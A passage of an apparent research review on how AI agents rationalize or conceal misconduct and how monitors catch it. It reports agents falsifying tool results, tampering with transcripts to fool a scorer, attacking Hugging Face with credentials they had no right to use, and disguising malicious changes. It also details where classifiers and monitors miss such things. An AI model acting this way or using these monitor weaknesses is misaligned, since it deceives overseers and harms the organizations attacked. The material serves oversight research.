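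The falsified results that Wijk and colleagues found were all small trials of a technique and easy to recognize. They saw no agent use a falsified result to present a false solution as real, but they could not rule out subtler cases, which would be designed to be harder to spot. Some agents also tried to remove evidence from earlier in their transcripts, apparently without success.

These percentages are a poor estimate of how often an agent working alone would tamper with its record. At least a dozen agents developed the techniques together, and nearly a hundred others copied them from the board. The 96 transcripts with clear evidence of falsified results are therefore closer to one group project than to 96 independent decisions.

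The agents made no comparable effort to disguise their chains of thought. A search of all the transcripts found no agent that planned to disguise them to fool the scorer, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read the whole scheme there. One agent wrote that its thoughts might not be logged. The investigators do not know why the agents thought this way. They suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about graders reading their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries not to train on them. The agents may also have picked up the idea from the paper on the test.

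If the first explanation is correct, keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought preserved the evidence in the situation the rule is meant for. A single incident can't confirm that, and graders had seen the chain of thought in some of OpenAI's recent training.

Whether the tampering concealed anything depended on the type of monitor. A chain-of-thought monitor could have read the agents' plans to falsify results. An action monitor would have seen the false results, but it could also have noticed the preparations, because an agent had to take visible steps before falsifying anything.

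The agents probably tried to alter the record rather than defend what they had done because of the kind of scorer they imagined. They expected it to find the first appearance of the flag in a transcript and check how the agent had obtained it. Arguing that the task was impossible would not have changed the result of that check, but altering the record might have. Agents that expected a judge with more discretion might have written excuses instead. No scorer ever read the transcripts, so the incident doesn't show whether the attempt would have worked.

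Jalilifard and colleagues' laboratory agents also favoured hiding, but their instructions, unlike those of the OpenAI agents, had asked for secrecy. The OpenAI agents often reasoned about getting around automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because a check blocked their next step. They rarely wrote about avoiding human notice, and the examples the investigators found were weak. In every case the investigators saw of agents discussing altering their transcripts, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer.

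This contrast offers only limited reassurance about AI monitoring, because an AI monitor is an automated check, and an agent that has no wish to deceive people may still treat it as another obstacle. The agents also didn't ask people for help, even though they seemed uninterested in deceiving them. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to the cheating or the attack, and none that did. One reasoned that reporting some exposed credentials was not its task.

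### Excuses that began with an admission

The agents rarely pretended that the attack was permitted. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that their own or other agents' conduct was unintended. They found no agent that had decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, added "task impossible, peers doing it", and continued.

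That is rationalization, but the agent was excusing the action to itself. It wrote the passage in its chain of thought, which the agents seem to have expected no scorer to read, and it began by admitting the fact that a monitor would try to establish.

The agents on the message board admitted that they were breaking the rules and argued for an exception, whereas Howe and Carroll's trained models had argued that forbidden answers complied with the rules. A monitor that checks whether the user authorized the action, as Anthropic's coding monitor does, would find the answer in the agent's own words. The admission is strong evidence against the agent, so a careful monitor should become more suspicious after reading the whole passage, including the excuse.

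Both parts of the excuse were also largely true. Many of the tasks were impossible, and of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Checking these claims would have confirmed them, so a monitor could not have caught the excuse the way it could catch a false claim of approval. It would have needed to recognize that neither an impossible task nor other agents' participation gives anyone permission to break into another company's systems.

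Because so many agents were joining, the transcripts can't show whether the excuse influenced any agent's decision, but they do contain the agents' stated aims. The investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
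| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. There is no category for a belief that the attack was allowed. The closest is an assignment from another agent, which an agent could mistake for authorization.

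Some agents treated the board as an authority. One had gained access to an email account and asked the board for consent to write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. In a separate case, an agent acted on a message that carried a digital signature, seemingly without verifying the signature, and reported that it had signed authorization. Even a valid signature would have proved only which agent sent the message. No agent on the board had any right to grant access to Hugging Face, so a monitor would need to check who gave the permission as well as whether the message was genuine.

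Some agents also raised ethical doubts in their reasoning, but the doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept investigating with credentials it had no right to use. For a monitor, such a doubt is useful evidence that the agent understood the problem, but much weaker evidence that it will stop.

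### Harmless labels and a sympathetic reader

A few agents described harmful changes as harmless. One submitted a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face and presented it as temporary diagnostics. Another added a malicious settings file with a description that made it sound like a routine format test. These are among the strongest examples Wijk and colleagues found of agents trying to avoid human notice.

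These agents mixed the two strategies, like an agent that logs the deletion of a table as routine cleanup. Their labels would conceal the changes from someone who saw only a list of titles, but would have to work as rationalizations for anyone who opened the changes. The investigators do not report how anyone at Hugging Face reacted to the labels, so the labels are evidence only of an attempt.

The investigators' own software judged the malicious change to the repository leniently. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the three investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent that wrote up this change did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern. It argued that the agent behind the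 change had approval from the board (the other agents taking part in the cheating and the attack) and possibly, as far as that agent knew, from the repository's owner.

Wijk and colleagues warn that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, without questioning it. This suggests that an AI reader can accept an excuse that wasn't written to persuade it. A transcript presents events in the order the agent met them and in the agent's terms, so a model summarizing it may repeat the agent's view of what was normal or approved. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of their software's errors. If that includes adopting the agent's perspective, this error counts as a failure to resist rationalization under the careful-reader test.

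The same software also missed things that were hidden. Its first search for deception overlooked the falsified tool results, which the investigators found only in follow-up work. A later search for tampering still missed some, including those of the agent that had founded the board. The investigators attribute most of these misses to falsifications that were complex and therefore hard for a model to follow. Nobody counted how often the readers failed in each way, so it's unknown which weakness was worse. The readers were also writing summaries, and a monitor that scores one action at a time for suspicion might behave differently.

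The investigators caution that the summaries may make the agents' reasoning and deception look more innocent than they were, which makes the findings about the attack less reliable. The finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people is especially uncertain because it depends on how a reader interprets the agents' motives, whereas a person can check for a falsified result by comparing a command with its output. OpenAI's researchers also had the impression that agents rarely deceived humans. The company's search for severe deception had found nothing notable, but it was still under way.

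GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it deliberately misled them, though they noticed no instance of this. Better instructions made its reports somewhat more reliable but did not remove the problem.

### Deception in METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that METR began for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, contains 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

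METR's *Progress Report* (2026) counts more than concealment as deception. Its examples include lying to users, discouraging them from investigating falsehoods, and erasing evidence. A false claim of permission could also count, so the totals don't show how the 25 cases divide between rationalization and concealment. They do show that overreach and deception often go together in the incidents METR collected. The *Progress Report* adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to complete the task or appear to complete it, much as the agents in ExploitGym did a few months later.

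None of the 44 incidents involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all if companies had used it. But the incidents were collected mainly for an assessment in February and March 2026. By July, agents had learned to falsify parts of the record that such monitoring depends on, though they used this ability only in small trials.

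The chain of thought may still expose much of this. A METR researcher spent several weeks testing Anthropic's monitors from the inside and defeated them with modest effort. METR judges that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

The catalogue can't show how common deception is. Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own evaluations, and its staff picked them as the most interesting from a quick review of cheating attempts. Another 21 came from documents Anthropic published about its models, 3 from an OpenAI post, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's share may be large only because it publishes a lot.

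METR also acknowledges that it could have missed much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. A collection of discovered incidents is likely to understate concealment more than rationalization. If a monitor accepts a rationalization, the case may never reach a catalogue, but the action is still in the record and a later reader can reconsider it. Successful concealment leaves that reader much less to find.

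The severity scores should also be read with caution. METR sorted the incidents into four broad tiers, and Claude Opus 4.7 placed each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents came from Anthropic's documents on that model. Given the problems with GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries, a second grader from another developer would be a sensible check.

### What OpenAI found in everyday coding

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time, to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for misbehaviour. The monitor read everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

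The monitor found agents disguising commands to get around monitors, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet and trying to manipulate users with planted instructions. Only the first is clearly concealment from a monitor. The others are forbidden actions that an agent could hide, defend or simply carry out. OpenAI reported no real case of sabotage or of scheming, which means a model secretly pursuing its own aims. It described models that were too eager to work around restrictions to reach a user's goal, which resembles the conduct in METR's catalogue.

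The monitor read 99.9% of the traffic, but it could still have missed much of the misbehaviour there. In OpenAI's one independent comparison, the monitor had flagged all the behaviour that employees reported on their own, as well as further cases. This is good evidence that the monitor catches misbehaviour people can see. But employees report only what they notice, so the comparison provides little evidence about actions that an agent hid from both them and the monitor.

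### Real systems inside a test

An agent that attacks a system may claim that the system is only part of a test. Anthropic found a difficult version of this problem when it reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six runs, four of which affected the same organization. Six runs is roughly one in 23,500 of those reviewed.

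The models had to complete a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a practice system and retrieves a flag. The scenario was fictional, but according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

A model in that position would be right that it was taking a test, but it would be wrong to infer that every system it could reach belonged to the test. A monitor that checked only whether an evaluation was under way would confirm the true part and let the attack continue. To find the error, the monitor would have to check who owned the system under attack. OpenAI found that models also say they suspect a test during real coding work, when even the belief that they are being tested is false.

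The instructions and the faulty set-up make an honest mistake plausible at the start of such a run, but how the model responds to signs that the target is real matters more. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models involved, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, each behaved differently once such signs emerged. A model that stops at that point has corrected a mistake, but one that notices the evidence and carries on, still describing the run as a test, is using the test as an excuse. A monitor can check that excuse against the evidence the model has just read. Six runs are too few to rank the three models by these differences.

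The agents that attacked Hugging Face could not claim the same misunderstanding. They were also in an evaluation, but some wrote that the breach was real, and one noted that the user had authorized only the target server. A monitor could have used those statements to reject any later claim that Hugging Face was part of the exercise.

The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April, about three months before the company disclosed it. Anthropic found all three by reviewing transcripts it already had, so at least some of the evidence was available before the review.

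## How monitors in use are built against both strategies

A monitor in daily use has to judge actions before they run, and every false alarm interrupts work. Anthropic has published detailed results for one such monitor, the permission classifier in its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, the classifier replaces the person who would otherwise approve commands one by one. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the default on every plan since version 2.1.283, so many people now rely on the classifier without having chosen it.

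### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removes the tool outputs mainly because a file or web page can contain planted instructions that could sway the classifier (prompt injection). Those instructions may still reach the agent, so a separate probe scans the outputs before the agent reads them.

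Anthropic compared several inputs for the classifier on a set of cases in which Claude had overreached. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier perform worse. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because its input didn't include their requests. Anthropic settled on tool calls plus user messages.

The comparison is weak evidence that the agent's arguments made the monitor perform worse, because it added two kinds of text at once. Anthropic offers two explanations, that a shorter transcript is easier to read and that it contains less of the agent's framing. It gives no figures for the comparison.

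OpenAI chose different inputs for the reviewer that monitors Codex, its own coding agent. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), this reviewer reads the agent's visible updates and the tool outputs as well as the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's private chain of thought. The paper reports that the reviewer rejected 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and approved 99.1% of real requests. Because the two companies used different test cases, their results don't show which choice of inputs is better.

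Anthropic's classifier also has some protection against concealment. It is instructed to judge what a command would do, regardless of how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents.

However, many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because version control records the edits for people to review. If an agent disabled a test in the project, as OpenAI's agent did during training, whoever reviewed the edits would have to catch it.

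### Results by stage

The classifier works in two stages. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding.

| Test cases | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
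| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 810 of the 850 false alarms. It also let through about five more of the 52 overreaching actions and 39 more of the synthetic ones.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to real work and also the least certain. It amounts to about nine misses in 52 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 9% to 30%. But Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, which leaves out actions that nobody noticed. The 17% is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier handles concealment. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, so its miss rate on new cases is probably higher than the 6.6% measured on them.

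### Excuses that the agent never offered

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook a loosely related remark by the user for consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of one similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

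The classifier never received the agent's prose, so it built these excuses from the user's own words. The small monitor in Howe and Carroll's experiment, by contrast, had been given an argument when it excused a violation. Removing the agent's reasons eliminates one source of bad excuses, but a monitor can still produce its own. Comparing verdicts with and without the agent's text would not detect this error, because it occurs in both conditions.

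Misses rose in the second stage, where the classifier could reason. But the second stage also lacked the first stage's instruction to err toward blocking, so the figures can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of a more lenient standard.

Anthropic has since written the point about consent into its rules. According to its current documentation, a user's message overrides an ordinary block only if it directly and specifically describes the action. A request to clean up a repository doesn't authorize a force-push, but a request to force-push a named branch does. Other rules, called hard denies, block an action whatever the user has said. By default, they cover sending sensitive data outside. The classifier can't misjudge consent under a hard deny because it doesn't have to consider it, but a user who wants the action must switch modes or run the command themselves.

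### Human approvers compared with the classifier

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human approvers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

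The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Only 6 of the commands the testers refused got past the classifier. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%, and 110 commands would still have gone through.

The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits what Anthropic sees among its users, who approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. People evidently push back when they are asked less often and the decision looks more consequential.

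Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Claude Code. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default, alongside a claim that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Several features of the design also favoured the classifier. The testers worked in a test environment, where none of their own code was at risk. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study probably did little to test the classifier's weak point, deciding what a vague remark permits. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

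These reservations are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but they limit the conclusion to people who click through prompts. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. The experiment also involved neither rationalization nor concealment. The command was in plain view and no agent was defending it, so the testers failed because they were not paying attention.

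Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and neither figure includes undetected harm.

Both kinds of approver can be wrong in ways that a fixed barrier can't. Willison prefers a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections an agent can reach, because AI-based checks don't behave predictably. Excuses can't influence a sandbox, and it holds whether or not anyone notices an attempt to get past it. But Anthropic points out that each new capability needs its own configuration, and that tasks that need network access break the isolation. OpenAI combines a sandbox with a reviewer. In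 an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which rejected 7.

### Scoring the action and the reasoning separately

A monitor that ignores the agent's reasons also discards evidence of intent. In OpenAI's tests, monitors usually did much better with access to the chain of thought. In Shiromani and Richter's collection, nearly a quarter of the hacks showed up only when the monitor could read the reasoning.

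Anthropic replies that checking actions and monitoring the chain of thought complement each other. Checking actions can catch a model that hides its reasoning but breaks a rule, while monitoring the chain of thought can catch one that reveals its intent in its reasoning even though its actions look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues take the same view of OpenAI's reviewer, warning that a model hiding its intent could submit a request that looks harmless or act within the sandbox, so chain-of-thought monitoring is needed as well.

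The reply is sound as long as somebody runs both monitors. Timing matters too, because the classifier acts before the command runs, while a chain-of-thought monitor that reviews a session afterwards can't undo a deletion. An action that looks harmless, with nothing incriminating in the reasoning, would get past both monitors.

A developer who has both monitors must still decide how to combine their scores. Suppose one monitor reads only an agent's command and scores it 0.9 for suspicion, while another reads only the agent's reasoning and scores it 0.1. The average is 0.5, so a system that flags runs at 0.6 or above would miss this one. If the system instead flags a run whenever either score is high, an excuse in the reasoning can't offset a suspicious action, and a hidden purpose can still be caught through the reasoning score.

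Using two monitors causes more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of acceptable runs and their mistakes are independent, together they flag 9.75%. To bring the total back to 5%, each monitor must be held to about 2.5%, which makes both miss more unacceptable runs. A good explanation can also no longer clear an innocent action. Neither monitor can detect contradictions between the reasoning and the commands, so the developer needs another step that compares them, and Shiromani and Richter's monitor gained little from such a comparison.

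### Checking a claim of permission against a record

The worked example of the deleted table showed that a monitor does better to check an excuse than to ignore it, but checking helps only if the monitor has something reliable to check against. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use genuine evidence of permission. Each of its 50 scenarios had one fixed operation, such as a refund, and four sets of evidence. Two sets made the operation lawful and two made it forbidden, for instance because somebody had withdrawn a delegation, so a reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets half of the cases wrong.

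Two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 test cases correctly. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, also correctly judged 99.1% of 1,215 requests from real access-control software, wrongly approving one and wrongly refusing ten. Some models can therefore apply permission evidence very accurately when it is complete and true.

Evidence may change before it reaches the monitor, because one model often summarizes a session for another. A summary can keep the claim that an action is authorized but drop the warning that nobody verified it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested 11 monitors on 40 risky actions, with and without that warning. Removing it raised Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate from 5% to 60% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 9% to 98%.

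Those jumps overstate how persuasive the bare claim was. With no claim, the same two models approved 24% and 75% of the actions, so part of each jump comes from removing a warning that had lowered approval. The warning also stopped safe requests. In a longer test that passed the claim through a summarizer and a memory module, Qwen2.5-14B refused every safe request while the warning was intact. After both steps, the three monitors in that test refused no safe requests but approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions.

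Telling the monitors to require verified permission helped some but made others worse. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, began refusing many more safe actions, even when the record marked the permission as verified. Hu recommends that software store the verification status as data attached to the claim, so that no model has to preserve it in prose, but he did not build or test such a system.

A related problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so everything it does looks authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the moment of delegation, when it can still detect that the task originated with an agent.

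Even a genuine approval may not cover what the agent goes on to do. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 published security advisories in which an approval or policy existed but the effect went beyond it. In 12 of them the product did more than the approval covered, and in the other 5 the approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed. An approval record therefore has to specify the exact action. For example, when a user of OpenAI's Codex overrules the reviewer, the software records an approval for that one action and one retry, and the reviewer checks the retry again.

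A trusted record mainly helps against rationalization, because the monitor can check an agent's claims against it. It helps against concealment only if the system refuses to run any action without a matching record, because stopping the action then doesn't depend on the monitor noticing it. This rule also blocks honest agents whose permission came from an unrecorded conversation.

Adding more reviewers can greatly increase the number of lawful requests blocked. When Jing and colleagues placed a second reviewer, GPT-OSS Safeguard, behind Qwen3.5-27B and required both to agree, the change removed the one wrongful approval but blocked another 171 lawful requests. They also found that a block doesn't always reflect a judgment. When a smaller model had to set out its findings in a structured format, 117 to 124 of its 160 answers were unusable. The system blocked those actions by default, so counting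 only blocked actions would have made that reviewer look very effective.

### Suspicion that blocks authorized actions

If outside text can mislead a monitor, a developer may want the monitor to distrust any action that depends on such text. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows why this rule can lead the monitor to distrust legitimate actions. For example, a user might ask an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent might look up her account number with a banking tool. The monitor would distrust the transfer because it depends on outside text, even though the user chose the recipient.

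In 24 matched test cases, the permission and the action stayed the same, and only the source of one necessary detail changed, from the user's message to a legitimate tool. Several defences use a signal that estimates how strongly outside text influenced an action. This harmless change moved the signal toward "attack" in all 24 cases. Making the action unauthorized, for example by sending the money to somebody else, also moved it toward "attack" on average, but by less than the harmless change did.

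The researchers then tested complete defences. With AgentWatcher switched on, attacks succeeded 0% of the time instead of 16%, but the agent's success at its ordinary tasks fell from 60% to 28%. Another defence, AttriGuard, blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones. That difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 36 points more blocking of authorized actions to 15 points more blocking of unauthorized ones, but there is no sign that AttriGuard blocked unauthorized actions more often. Its final review was stricter with unauthorized actions, but an earlier automatic step let more of them through without review.

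Twenty-four constructed cases can't show how often this happens in real use. AttriGuard did better when the researchers let agents continue after a block. On 14 natural tasks with conflicting outside text, it cut the unauthorized outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. But the user didn't get the intended result in any of the nine runs where it blocked an action equivalent to the one the user had authorized.

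These defences treat text from tools as untrustworthy, while a monitor designed to resist rationalization treats text from the agent that way. Both can confuse how much a piece of text influenced an action with whether anyone permitted the action. Anthropic's classifier leaves such text out, so it doesn't have to judge the text's influence, and it uses the user's messages to determine whether the action was permitted.

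### Logs that the agent cannot alter

Every check on an agent's actions assumes the record shows what the agent did. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool could overwrite. It recommends storage that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, or that at least reveals any change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks companies that deploy agents to protect their logs and make tampering evident.

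One common way to reveal changes to a log is a Merkle tree. The software computes a short digital fingerprint of each entry, then repeatedly combines fingerprints in pairs until a single one represents the whole log. Changing any entry changes this final fingerprint, so an auditor who kept an earlier copy of the final fingerprint will notice. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the software needs only the fingerprints along the entry's path to the top, which is about 27 steps for 80 million entries. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of that size took only 3 kilobytes.

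Logging takes little computing power, but logs often contain private data, so the developer has to limit what goes into them and who can read them. A protected log also preserves any entry that was false when it was written, so it would have kept the entries that agents falsified during the Hugging Face attack. The entries therefore have to come from software that the agent can't influence and that records the command as it runs.

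That kind of log is the most direct remedy for hidden actions and false reports. It helps much less with a hidden purpose, since a log can record a command correctly without showing why the agent ran it. It helps against rationalization only when the excuse includes a claim about past events that the monitor can look up.

### Structured hints for a weaker monitor

An accurate record is of little use if the monitor overlooks the important line. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used conventional software to add notes to the record before a cheap monitor read it. The notes link steps that use the same file, mark security-sensitive actions, and point out effects that the task didn't allow. To identify those effects, another model first reads only the user's task and lists the permitted operations, so the agent can't influence what counts as permitted.

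The monitor then selects suspicious parts of the record and scores only those. The researchers tested six inexpensive models on 1,037 difficult attacks, after removing all the agent's reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the notes raised the catch rate for five of the six models, by up to 19 percentage points for the weakest ones and up to 8 for the others. But Qwen3.6-Flash, which they single out for its performance, still caught only 51.8% of the attacks.

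They also had Claude Opus 5 sort 200 failures of each monitor by cause, before and after adding the notes. The table shows the original 1,200 failures and how many the notes corrected.

| Why the monitor failed without the notes | Failures | Corrected by the notes |
|---|---|---|
| It did not notice the attack | 621 | 149 (24.0%) |
| It noticed only part of the attack | 34 | 7 (20.6%) |
| It described the harm but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 63 (23.1%) |
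| It recognized the attack but scored it too low | 272 | 86 (31.6%) |

With the notes, the monitors seldom overlooked an attack, and the stronger ones almost never did. Yet they correctly flagged only 24% of the attacks they had overlooked without the notes. In many of the other cases, they noticed the attack but excused it or scored it too low. The researchers had removed the agent's reasoning, so the monitors can't have taken their innocent explanations from it. They must have either inferred them from the agent's actions or made them up, as Anthropic's classifier did.

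In a smaller test, adding a description of how an agent might try to deceive the monitor helped the two more capable models. With a sceptical description, GPT-5.4-mini's catch rate rose from 43% to 60%, while the weakest model's fell from 18% to 14%. GPT-5.4-mini's false-alarm rate stayed the same, so it hadn't simply become stricter, whereas the judges in *Gaming the Judge* mostly did after a warning. The test used only 200 attacks, and some of its results are hard to explain. For example, removing one kind of note raised GPT-5.4-mini's catch rate.

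The notes need little computation, and using a more expensive model to write the list of permitted operations made little difference. A stronger model was most useful in the scoring step. When GPT-4.1-mini both selected the evidence and scored it, it caught 18% of the attacks in the smaller test. When it only selected the evidence and Qwen3.6-Flash did the scoring, they caught 46%, close to the 51% that Qwen3.6-Flash caught by doing both. The small model here only has to judge what deserves a closer look, unlike a small monitor that passes on only what it has flagged, and the larger model reads a short selection instead of the whole record.
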